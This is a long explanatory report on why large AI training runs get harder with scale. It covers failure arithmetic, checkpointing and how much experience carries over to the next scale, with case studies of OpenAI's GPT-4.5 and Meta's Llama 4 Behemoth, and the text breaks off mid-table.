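# Training runs at a new scale: why experienced AI labs struggle, and what experience carries over

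## What a large training run involves and what changes when it grows

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is one continuous job that sets these parameters by processing data on many chips. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, teaches the model to predict text and other data, and can occupy a cluster of networked chips for months. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), commonly eight to a server. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts later industry runs at 100,000 to 200,000.

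Labs such as OpenAI and Meta had already trained leading models, but they ran into serious trouble on larger clusters, OpenAI with GPT-4.5 and Meta with Llama 4 Behemoth. Their difficulties raise the questions of how much a lab's experience at one scale helps at the next, and whether the leading lab loses some of its advantage each time training runs get larger.

### One step on many chips

A run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, every group of chips takes its own portion of the data and computes the model's predictions. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the real text, and training reduces it. The chips then work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. The groups exchange their gradients and add them up, and a rule called the optimizer uses the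 total to adjust the parameters. In Meta's tests on clusters of up to 98,000 GPUs, a normal step took about 20 seconds.

Large models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, lists the usual ones. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips, and tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside a layer. Mixture-of-experts models pass each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of their many sub-networks, and expert parallelism spreads those sub-networks over the cluster. A chip therefore needs results from other chips many times during each training step, as well as at the end of the step.

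Most large runs use synchronous training, in which all chips must finish each step together. The sum of gradients is incomplete until the last chip has contributed, so the others have to wait. Chips that went ahead with partial sums would have different parameters, and the copies of the model would drift apart. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in pretraining, explains that a step therefore advances no faster than the slowest chip it depends on, and stops if any such chip stops.

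*Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly one bad part can affect the rest. When four chips pass data round in a ring and one sends slowly, the delay spreads from chip to chip until all four finish late. In a real case, a defective GPU left every chip in a job stuck on network communication almost at once, with no error message on any machine. The job failed ten minutes later, when a timeout expired. Engineers reproduced the fault only after training a small test model on several machines for more than six hours.

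### Checkpoints and lost time

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the full state of a run: the parameters, the optimizer's state and the random-number seeds. After a failure, engineers or their software must find the faulty machine, replace it, restart the job, reconnect the chips and load the last checkpoint. The run then repeats every step it had taken since that checkpoint.

A run's effective training time is the share of clock time in which it makes progress. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) count three losses against it: repeated work, restarts and time spent saving checkpoints. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but adds to the time spent saving.

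### Why size alone causes trouble

Suppose that each server fails at a steady rate of r failures a day. A cluster of N servers then has N × r failures a day, and the average time between them is

T = 1 / (N × r)

Ten times as many servers means a tenth of the time between failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, uses the same relation chip by chip, and Kokolis and colleagues found that it held in the records of Meta's research clusters for jobs above 32 GPUs. If each failure costs an amount of time R, a run makes progress for T − R out of every T:

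effective training time = (T − R) / T

In a hypothetical example with 2 failures per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 1,000 servers has a failure every 12 hours, and one of 10,000 has a failure every 72 minutes. If each failure loses 10 minutes of training in total, the smaller cluster has an effective training time of almost 99% and the larger one about 86%. At 72,000 servers, failures come every 10 minutes and the run makes no progress, even though each server is as reliable as in the smaller clusters.

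Large clusters fail often even when their parts are very reliable. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical time between failures of a single GPU at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or nine to eleven years, but gives a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs a 91% chance of breaking down within three hours. The number of failures grows with the size of the cluster, and each one idles the whole cluster, so the wasted machine time grows with the square of the size. In the invented example, it rises from about 330 server-hours a day to about 33,000. *Checkmate* (2025) derives the same quadratic growth for work lost around checkpoints.

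The 86% also depends on what the 10 minutes include. If they cover only the restart, repeating lost work and saving checkpoints take additional time. Kokolis and colleagues cite a classic rule that the best interval between checkpoints is the square root of (2 × saving time × time between failures). If saving takes one minute, the 10,000-server cluster should save every 12 minutes. It then repeats an average of 6 minutes of work after each failure, and their fuller formula for effective training time gives about 72% instead of 86%.

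R also grows with the number of GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues found that the time needed to set up connections between chips rose from 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs to about 200 seconds at 98,000. For 100,000 GPUs, they give a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute stall after each one, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

In a recent run on a much smaller cluster, effective training time fell well short of what the simple formula predicts. The lab Reflection pretrained its first open-weight model on 6,144 GPUs over 21.9 days. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 103 recoveries, with a median of 9.7 minutes to the first new step. The cluster served other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days. Over the rest, the job recovered once every 4.7 hours on average, so the formula would predict an effective training time of about 97%. The reported figure was 77%, partly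 because it counts the 1.7 days and repeated work as lost time, and partly because the median doesn't reflect the longest outages. The 77% doesn't account for the chips' gradual return to full speed. Including that slow return, Reflection lost about an hour to a typical restart, and 19 times the job crashed again before it was back at full speed.

Engineers can loosen the requirement that all chips train in sync. Decoupled DiLoCo divides a cluster into groups that train separately and merge their parameters from time to time, so a failure stops one group while the others continue. In a simulation where each chip fails once a year, ordinary synchronous training that can't continue on fewer chips falls from 72% effective time at 150,000 chips to 18% at 2.4 million. A cluster divided into 16 groups falls from 99% to 86% over the same range. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips,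 so these figures test the arithmetic of failure more than the behavior of a real cluster of that size.

The steady failure rate is a simplification. On one of Meta's research clusters, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year, as driver bugs, new checks and a batch of bad network links came and went. Failures are also concentrated on particular machines. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup on a cluster of 63 servers, found that three of them accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. It also describes a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 servers but not in tests on two to four. A larger run can therefore bring faults the lab has not seen before, as well as more of the old ones.

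### Four kinds of trouble

Effective training time measures only some of what can go wrong. Public accounts of difficult runs mix four kinds of trouble:

- **Infrastructure faults** are failures of chips, cables, storage, power or the software that connects them. They cost clock time, and the formula above describes them.
- **Numerical errors and instability** include loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the loss, and silent data corruption, a wrong result from faulty hardware that raises no error message. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) concludes from accounts by Meta and Google that silent corruption occurs regularly at scale.
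- **Poor design or data choices** are decisions about the model's structure, its training text or its settings that turn out badly. The cluster may work perfectly throughout.
- **Disappointing returns** follow a sound run whose model improves on its predecessor by less than the lab had hoped for the money.

They are hard to tell apart even from the inside. NVIDIA's report on its *Nemotron-H* (2025) models lists numerical instability, bad data, broken GPUs and network faults among the causes of job failures, and stresses the work of tracing each failure to its cause. Kokolis and colleagues warn that engineers often blame the wrong part. For example, a timeout may look like a network fault when one chip is stuck loading data. From outside, the last two kinds are the hardest to separate, because a weak model may reflect either a mistake that another team would have avoided or a limit that any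 team would have met.

### Learning curves and carry-over

A learning curve shows how the cost, time or failure rate of repeating a task changes with experience, usually by falling. Economists fit it with a formula, which can include a term for how much of the earlier experience still counts. Reflection's run shows this kind of improvement within a single job. Effective training time rose from 73.2% to 92.3% after a planned relaunch that combined fixes to alerts, checkpoint timing and the detection of bad hardware, although the second figure covers only the last 3.4 days.

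Carry-over is the share of such experience that still helps at the next scale. Measuring it requires comparing failure rates per server, because the total number of failures rises with size whatever the lab has learned. Suppose a lab starts with 1,000 servers and 6 failures a day per 1,000 servers, then reduces that rate to 2 before moving to 10,000 servers. If the rate there starts at 2, carry-over is full, and the extra failures come from size alone. If it starts at 6, where a lab without experience would start, the reset is full. Any rate in between is a partial reset. At 3, for instance, three quarters of the improvement carries over.

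If each failure loses 10 minutes, effective training time on the new cluster is about 86%, 58% and 79% in these three cases. Improving from 6 to 2 added less than 3 percentage points on the old cluster but adds almost 28 on the new one, so the same experience becomes more valuable as clusters grow, provided that it carries over.

For other kinds of trouble, a lab can count the days it takes to trace a numerical error, or the de-risking runs (smaller or shorter runs made to find problems early) it needs before the main run. It can also compare the final loss with the prediction of a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier runs that predicts loss from compute, model size and data. All of these measures are imperfect. Kokolis and colleagues observed that the recorded failure rate tends to rise when operators add a new health check, because the check reveals faults that were probably there before.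 A jump in failures on a new cluster therefore does not prove that a lab has lost experience.

### Why the answer matters for security

Governments and labs worry that training methods will be stolen. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that stolen techniques and design know-how could save an adversary years of work. They say such insights are often compact and easy to pass on, sometimes in a short conversation.

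If practical experience decides whether a large run succeeds, a stolen written recipe is worth less than this suggests, because the thief must still learn to keep the cluster running and to recognise when a run is going wrong. RAND's study draws on expert opinion and existing literature, and its claim about compactness fits a new model design better than skill at repairing a failing job. However, *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law do not stop unwritten expertise from spreading when researchers change employers, so a rival who hires the right engineers may get what the documents lack.

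If much of a leading lab's experience stops applying at each jump in scale, its head start is shorter, because it has to relearn at each new size while its followers can wait for working equipment and published fixes. The lead lasts longer if nearly all of that experience carries over, and the engineers who have it then deserve as much protection as the lab's files.

### How far to trust the evidence

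Most of what outsiders know about these runs comes from the labs themselves or from anonymous sources. Technical papers are the best source because they define their measures and give figures that others can check against each other. But the figures are self-reported, and researchers presenting a solution have a reason to make the problem look serious. Some papers are also unclear about what was measured. For example, Salpekar and colleagues call their 18-minute failure interval an estimate in one place and production data in another.

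On-the-record statements from staff rank next. Staff were present and put their names to what they say, but they choose which problems to mention and seldom give numbers. Press reports with unnamed sources rank lower. A careful outlet will have compared several accounts, but readers cannot tell who the sources were or what they wanted. Analysts often combine private contacts, supply-chain data and guesswork without saying which is which, so their claims rank below press reports. Rumour has no traceable origin, so it can suggest where to look but cannot support a conclusion.

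## OpenAI: from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its next much larger model, which staff called Orion, came out as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Two public accounts cover the time between. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal*, drawing on unnamed sources, described a project that was late, expensive and disappointing. In April 2025 OpenAI published a recording of its chief executive, Sam Altman, interviewing three of the people who had trained the model. They also described delays and faults, but were proud of the result. The accounts share enough dates and details to check one against the other.

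### What the press reported

OpenAI's first reported setback after GPT-4 was Arrakis, a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Its engineers began work on the model in late 2022. The Information reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had scrapped the launch by the middle of 2023 because the model ran less efficiently than expected. If so, success with GPT-4 had not enabled OpenAI to predict how efficiently a different design would run.

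Reports about Orion began in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Orion model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* cites The Information's finding that Orion improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was better at language but not consistently better at programming, and OpenAI researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training text. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, anonymous staff told reporters that Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training but then improved less than hoped. Bloomberg also reported that Orion had fallen short and, according to Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, described similar difficulties at Google and Anthropic.

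The *Journal*'s report of 20 December, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, said that the project had been under way for more than 18 months and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected to see GPT-5 by the middle of 2024. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, but new problems appeared each time and the results fell short of researchers' hopes. ITdaily's *OpenAI’s new GPT-5 model does not seem to meet expectations* adds from the same report that the first run went more slowly than planned, which raised doubts about how long the next stages would take. The sources said that, at best, Orion outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but by too little to justify the cost of running it.

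The *Journal* also estimated the cost of a six-month run at about half a billion dollars, using public and private figures for the various parts of such a run. This was a general estimate, though later retellings sometimes present it as the cost of each Orion run. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure.

*The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune* two days before the launch, cites two former OpenAI employees who said the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. The sources for all four reports are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so the similar reports don't amount to four independent confirmations.

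### What the staff described

The three staff members in the recorded conversation were Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining for GPT-4.5; Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who works on making models learn more from the same data. They said the project had begun about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew a large new cluster was on its way. The goal was a model ten times "smarter" than GPT-4, meaning the improvement that ten times the compute should produce.

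Preparation for GPT-4.5 took about a year. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations, describes studies in which the team checked whether each proposed improvement still helped as models grew. OpenAI also carried out several very large de-risking runs. For six to nine months before the launch, the people designing the model worked closely with those building the computer systems so that the model's shape would suit the hardware.

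The main run still started with many problems unresolved. Tootoonchian said OpenAI almost always starts runs this way, because waiting to fix every problem would delay them unreasonably. The team has to judge which problems it can fix while training continues.

No single cluster had enough chips for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI trained it across several. Tootoonchian said that the software stack that trained GPT-4 could not have done this unchanged, and that OpenAI had to alter how it managed the state of the run, which is what a checkpoint saves. Training across clusters is harder because the chips must exchange results over longer and usually slower links while the rest of the job waits.

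Tootoonchian said that even the new stack was at the edge of what staff could keep up with, and that another tenfold increase would require fault tolerance designed together with the model. For instance, he wanted the network to route around its own faults without the training program having to detect them.

He also said that failure rates are high early in the life of a new generation of hardware, when engineers don't yet understand its faults, and fall significantly later in the run. A lab that plans with the later rate will expect too much progress in the first weeks. In the earlier example of a 10,000-server cluster, tripling the failure rate cut effective training time from 86% to 58%.

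Experience may explain only part of the fall in failures. Weak chips and cables tend to fail early, so a cluster becomes more reliable as operators replace them, even if the engineers learn nothing. If the engineers have learned to prevent certain faults, their next cluster of the same type should start with a lower failure rate, whereas if they have only replaced weak parts, it should start with about the same rate as the last one. The staff gave no failure rates that would separate the two effects.

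### Comparing the accounts

The dates are consistent. Two years before April 2025 is the spring of 2023, and the *Journal*'s "more than 18 months" puts the start before the end of June 2023. If preparation took a year, the main run began around the spring of 2024. The model could hardly have been ready for release by the middle of that year, since it still needed months of pretraining, followed by further training and safety tests. Either Microsoft's expectation came from an earlier plan, or the main run began later than OpenAI had intended.

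The number of runs is less clear. The *Journal*'s two large runs could be a failed attempt and a second try, or one of OpenAI's "very large" de-risking runs followed by the main run, in which case the first did its job by exposing problems. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, an interview on the day of the launch, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Chen, who then held that post, about the reported restarts. Chen said that the company often stops its runs, examines them and restarts them, and that it had done so with GPT-4 too. An employee who expected a run to finish could therefore see an interruption as a failure, even if the people who planned it considered it routine.

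Chen's answer makes the restarts less remarkable, but it doesn't contradict the report of slow progress, which the staff's own account supports. They recalled that the estimated time to completion on a status tracker fell from something like two years to a figure they could take seriously, after they fixed a few problems and the run sped up. A run planned for six months, for example, would be moving at a quarter of its intended speed if the tracker showed two years remaining. Morale improved when the estimate fell, and Paino remembered that some changes made during the run helped more than expected. The slow run in the *Journal*'s report may be a different one, but the staff's on-the-record account is evidence that at least one large run for this model began far too slowly.

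Accounts of the model's quality conflict. The *Journal*'s anonymous sources, who spoke before OpenAI had finished the model, said that researchers had hoped for more. The staff, who spoke after its release and had reason to defend it, said that users liked GPT-4.5 much more than they had expected.

### The torch.sum bug

The staff described one fault in detail. OpenAI had built tools to tell whether a problem came from a failing machine, corrupted data, a mistake in the machine-learning code or a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. Several problems were still unsolved during the run, and they seemed to have separate causes because their symptoms differed. The team voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one received the fewest votes.

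Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* traces the bug to torch.sum, a function for adding up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source library that many labs use to build and train models. OpenAI had written most of its own operations in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, and fell back on PyTorch only for minor cases. An engineer reading the code noticed that the run was using a path through the function that most users would never reach. Once the engineers fixed the faulty line, the other open problems disappeared.

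The crashes happened only about once every hundred or thousand steps, and Tootoonchian said it would have been easy to dismiss them. OpenAI has not published the length of its steps, but if they took 20 seconds, as Meta measured in its largest tests, one crash in a thousand steps would mean one every five and a half hours. Reflection's much smaller cluster recovered from failures of all kinds about that often, so a team could easily mistake such crashes for ordinary hardware faults, restart the job each time, and never look for a bug.

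Weights & Biases instead describes the bug as causing wrong results without an error message. Both descriptions may be correct, since a program that occasionally reads from the wrong place in memory will sometimes crash and sometimes continue with a wrong number. That would also explain why one bug had several symptoms.

A smaller test could easily have missed it. If the fault struck individual chips at random and caused one crash per 1,000 steps on the full cluster, a de-risking run on a tenth of the chips would crash from it only once per 10,000 steps, or roughly every two days. A short test might not crash at all, and a single unexplained crash would attract little attention.

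Some of this experience spreads to other labs more easily than the rest. A correction to a public library saves every lab that uses it, including OpenAI's competitors, from having to discover the problem. The habit of investigating a crash that occurs once in a thousand steps is harder to copy. OpenAI's staff said that about half of the worrying signals they noticed in a run turned out to be harmless, so they also need some tolerance for false alarms.

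### Doing it a second time

Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Paino estimated five to ten people for a task that had once occupied much of the company. The original effort took hundreds of people, according to a press account of the conversation, although Deciphr AI applies Altman's phrase about hundreds of people to GPT-4.5.

Nobody has tested the estimate as he stated it, and the two teams would not be doing the same work. The hundreds included people who invented methods, wrote tools, gathered data and made mistakes that nobody now needs to repeat. The five to ten would start with all of those results, plus newer chips and a software stack built for a larger model. The smaller team size is mostly evidence of how much experience a lab can store in code and equipment. The estimate also concerns a return to an old scale. GPT-4.5, which was a step to a new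 one, took two years and a very large team, even though many of its members could draw on what OpenAI had learned from GPT-4.

OpenAI's account suggests that experience only partly carries over to the next scale up. OpenAI kept its methods for predicting results and testing changes, and its discipline in tracking down errors. But it had to change its software for managing a run, and its staff had to learn the faults of new hardware. The conversation provides no basis for estimating what percentage carried over.

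Selsam added that it helps enormously to know that someone else has already succeeded. The first lab to reach a new scale cannot tell whether a disappointing loss curve reflects a bug, a bad design or a limit of the method, and it may abandon an approach that would have worked. A later lab knows from the leader's product announcement alone that a good result is possible, so it knows to keep looking for the mistake.

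### Two unconfirmed stories

There are also rumours about mistakes in OpenAI's runs. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, repeats an unnamed person's claim that GPT-4's training was slow and went wrong at first because the chips added up their results in 16-bit numbers.

Adding in this format can go badly wrong. The usual 16-bit floating-point number, called FP16, has 11 significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size:

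- Between 1 and 2, the gap is about 0.001.
- Between 1,024 and 2,048, it is exactly 1.
- Between 2,048 and 4,096, it is 2.

Suppose a chip adds 1 to a running total 10,000 times in FP16. The total is correct up to 2,048. The next total should be 2,049, but FP16 cannot represent that number, so the chip rounds it back to 2,048. The same thing happens at every later addition, so the final total is 2,048 instead of 10,000, almost five times too small. In the post, the total sticks at 1,024 and is ten times too small, but FP16 can represent 1,025 exactly.

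In training, the numbers would be gradients from different chips, and small contributions would vanish whenever the running total was large. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, but this error always drops the small contributions, so it can push the parameters in the wrong direction step after step. The remedy is to keep the running total in a 32-bit number, which can count up by ones to more than 16 million. Adding the values in pairs also works in this example, because the intermediate totals stay similar in size.

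The mechanism is real, but nothing else supports the claim that it affected GPT-4. The story may be a garbled account of the torch.sum bug, since both involve a faulty sum in an OpenAI run. The author also asked the unnamed person whether training runs fail in a handful of standard ways that a lab can learn once. The person thought not, and expected new problems at each new scale, even among numerical errors.

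The second story is about how OpenAI measured progress on GPT-4.5. A lab tests a model on held-out text, which it keeps out of the training data. The usual score is perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and is lower when the model predicts the text better. If the test text was in the training data after all, the model can score well from memory. OpenAI's staff said their best test was the company's own code, because they knew it was not available elsewhere, and they joked that a model is its loss on this code.

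*Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an analysis from the firm SemiAnalysis, makes a claim that undercuts this confidence. It reports that OpenAI's researchers saw promising signs of generalisation during their scaling experiments for GPT-4.5, but realised in the middle of a run that people had copied parts of the company's code directly from public sources, and that the model had been reproducing code it had memorised from its training data. The analysis doesn't identify a source for this claim.

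A test with this flaw would be especially misleading in scaling work. Larger models memorise more, so copied passages would make each increase in size seem to help more than it did, and a forecast based on those scores would be too optimistic. Selsam warned more generally in the conversation that changes which improve memorisation can make a model seem smarter.

The claim and the staff's praise are compatible if OpenAI found the copied passages, removed them and continued to use the rest. Speaking after the run was over, the staff called the code "still the best thing" they had, which would fit that sequence. The analysts may also have been misinformed. The story is a plausible example of a data mistake, but weak evidence of what went wrong with GPT-4.5.

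### Did GPT-4.5 fail?

On the day of the launch, Chen denied that returns were falling. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection. By the company's convention, each whole-number step in a GPT name stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, counting improvements in efficiency, and each half step stands for a tenfold increase, so the name GPT-4.5 reflected a tenfold increase over GPT-4.

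A model can match its projection and still disappoint. For example, if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, which is in the range of published fits, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 21%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%. The Information's sources compared the improvement from GPT-4 to Orion with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the convention held, compute grew a hundredfold in the earlier step and only tenfold in the later one, so the scaling law predicts a smaller improvement from GPT-4 to Orion.

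The report about the first quarter of training also fits. After a quarter of a tenfold run, the model would have used two and a half times GPT-4's compute. Its loss should be about 4% lower, so it might seem roughly level with GPT-4. The remaining three quarters would lower the loss by about another 7%. These figures don't show whether GPT-4.5 followed its curve. OpenAI hasn't published the predicted and final loss, and Chen had a commercial interest in promoting the model.

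The published test scores show clear gains from pretraining, but larger ones from another method. OpenAI had begun to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) include one of these, o3-mini:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME '24 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
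| MMMLU (multilingual) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beats GPT-4o on every test. The improvement over the original GPT-4 of 2023 is probably larger, because GPT-4o was a later and better model. However, o3-mini is far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on one of the coding tests. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in about 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of question. Chen gave higher figures in the interview, 60% and almost 70%.

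The price was the greater problem. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that these prices were 15 to 30 times those of GPT-4o. Altman warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks", and OpenAI's technical paper stated that it was not a frontier model, a line the company deleted within hours. OpenAI also lacked the computing capacity to offer the model to all paying users at once.

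GPT-4.5 did not last long as a leading product. At launch, OpenAI was already considering whether to keep offering it to developers in the long term, because it needed so much compute to run. *‘GPT-4.5’ directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's site, includes an item on GPT-4.5's removal from the model menu on ChatGPT's website.

Whether GPT-4.5 failed therefore depends on the goal. OpenAI completed the run and produced a better model than GPT-4o, and there's no good evidence that a technical fault damaged the final result. As a commercial product, it was poor value beside smaller reasoning models. If the two former employees Kahn cites are right that OpenAI meant it to be GPT-5, it also missed the company's own target. Staff said they were aiming for a tenfold step, which suggests it wasn't meant to be GPT-5, but they said this after OpenAI had chosen the name.

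Of the four kinds of trouble, OpenAI's most closely matches disappointing returns. The infrastructure faults and the bug took time to fix, but the staff reported that they had overcome them. They also said that compute no longer limited OpenAI's best models, and that some kinds of data now did. Selsam's group therefore looked for ways to make models learn more from each piece of text, in steps of 10% or 20%. If Google and Anthropic met similar disappointments in late 2024, a shared limit of this sort is a better explanation than a mistake specific to OpenAI.

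### GPT-5 and after

OpenAI responded by changing its method. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated this because OpenAI does not publish compute figures.

Epoch explains that until about September 2024, labs typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the stage that follows. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that with these methods, a lab can reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustrative example, a lab that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining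 and the same $2 million on post-training. In a footnote, Epoch expects GPT-4.5's actual cost to be closer to $500 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, because post-training a very large model requires slow, expensive experiments and specially prepared data, and competitors such as Anthropic were gaining ground. Although the final run was smaller, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, with much of it going to experiments.

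The smaller run is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could not manage larger ones. A lab that could build a better model for less money would do so even if its last big run had gone perfectly. But the choice did mean that OpenAI's next flagship made less use of what its staff had learned about keeping a giant run going. GPT-5's reception also resembled Orion's. Before the release, The Information reported that the improvement over GPT-4 was again much smaller than GPT-4's over GPT-3, according to The Decoder.

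Analysts expected large pretraining runs to return. Epoch reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, after which further growth would require a larger overall budget. It concluded that the model it called GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, from the newsletter tmychow, made a case based on running costs. Reasoning models write long chains of text before they answer, and customers pay for every token. A larger and better-pretrained model needs fewer tokens to reach the same answer, so it becomes cheaper at some level of use. These savings did not rescue GPT-4.5, which OpenAI sold without the reasoning training it needed to benefit from them.

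Outsiders know little about the runs behind OpenAI's later models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, show that the company completed their training, but not how many attempts it took or how much of the improvement came from pretraining. There is still no published compute figure to test Epoch's forecast for GPT-6 against. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were for safety reasons and are not evidence of trouble with scale.

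## Meta: the design and data choices behind Llama 4 Behemoth

OpenAI finished GPT-4.5 and sold it, but Meta has never released its own largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it previewed in April 2025. Meta had released a leading model only a year earlier. According to the most detailed public explanation, decisions about Behemoth's design and training data were to blame.

### What Meta announced

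On 5 April 2025 Meta released the models Scout and Maverick and previewed Behemoth, which was still in training. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth had 16 experts and nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for any one token. Meta was training it on more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, using 32,000 GPUs. Meta claimed that the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests.

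Meta had already trained a smaller model, Maverick, partly by distillation from Behemoth. In distillation, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the correct token alone. Meta credited distillation for much of Maverick's quality.

The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because the model did worse than hoped on reasoning and mathematics. According to The Decoder's *Meta reportedly prepares to launch Llama 4 after delays and internal overhaul*, which cites the same outlet, Meta responded by changing both the architecture and how it managed the project. Staff had argued for more than a year about whether to adopt a mixture of experts. The Chinese lab DeepSeek's success with that design was a turning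 point, and Meta set up "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's methods.

A dispute over a leaderboard followed within days of the release. Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In its announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" but didn't explain that the public would get a different one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. The site's rules did not specifically forbid this, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The public version ranked below several older models when LMArena tested it.

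Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview and LeCun's statement that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. The dispute was about Maverick, but Behemoth's scores come from the same announcement, and outsiders have never been able to test Behemoth.

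### What became of Behemoth

In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had postponed Behemoth again. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025), Meta first planned to release the model in April, then in June, then in the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release, and staff worried that it would not live up to Meta's public claims. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta had never publicly committed to a date.

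The *New York Times* reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. The teams stopped testing it after Meta announced a new AI laboratory, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, which relays the report. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that the laboratory's leaders had discussed abandoning the model, according to the passage Siegler quotes. Meta replied that it had never released everything it developed (reprinted in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*).

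Later accounts are blunter, though they add little independent evidence. eMarketer's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* cites a report in the trade paper DigiTimes that Meta scrapped the model, and Lockwood's *Llama 4* says Meta aborted it for poor performance. The best-supported version is that Meta completed the run, disliked the result and moved on. None of these accounts lists hardware as a cause, although a job on 32,000 GPUs must have had frequent interruptions.

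### A small step in compute

Behemoth was much larger than Meta's previous flagship by some measures but not others. The compute and utilisation figures below come from an estimate in the forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*.

| | Llama 3 405B | Llama 4 Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | nearly 2 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | 405 billion | 288 billion |
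| GPUs | about 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Training data | about 15 trillion tokens | more than 30 trillion tokens |
| Training compute (operations) | about 4 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of the chips' peak speed used | about 40% | about 20% |

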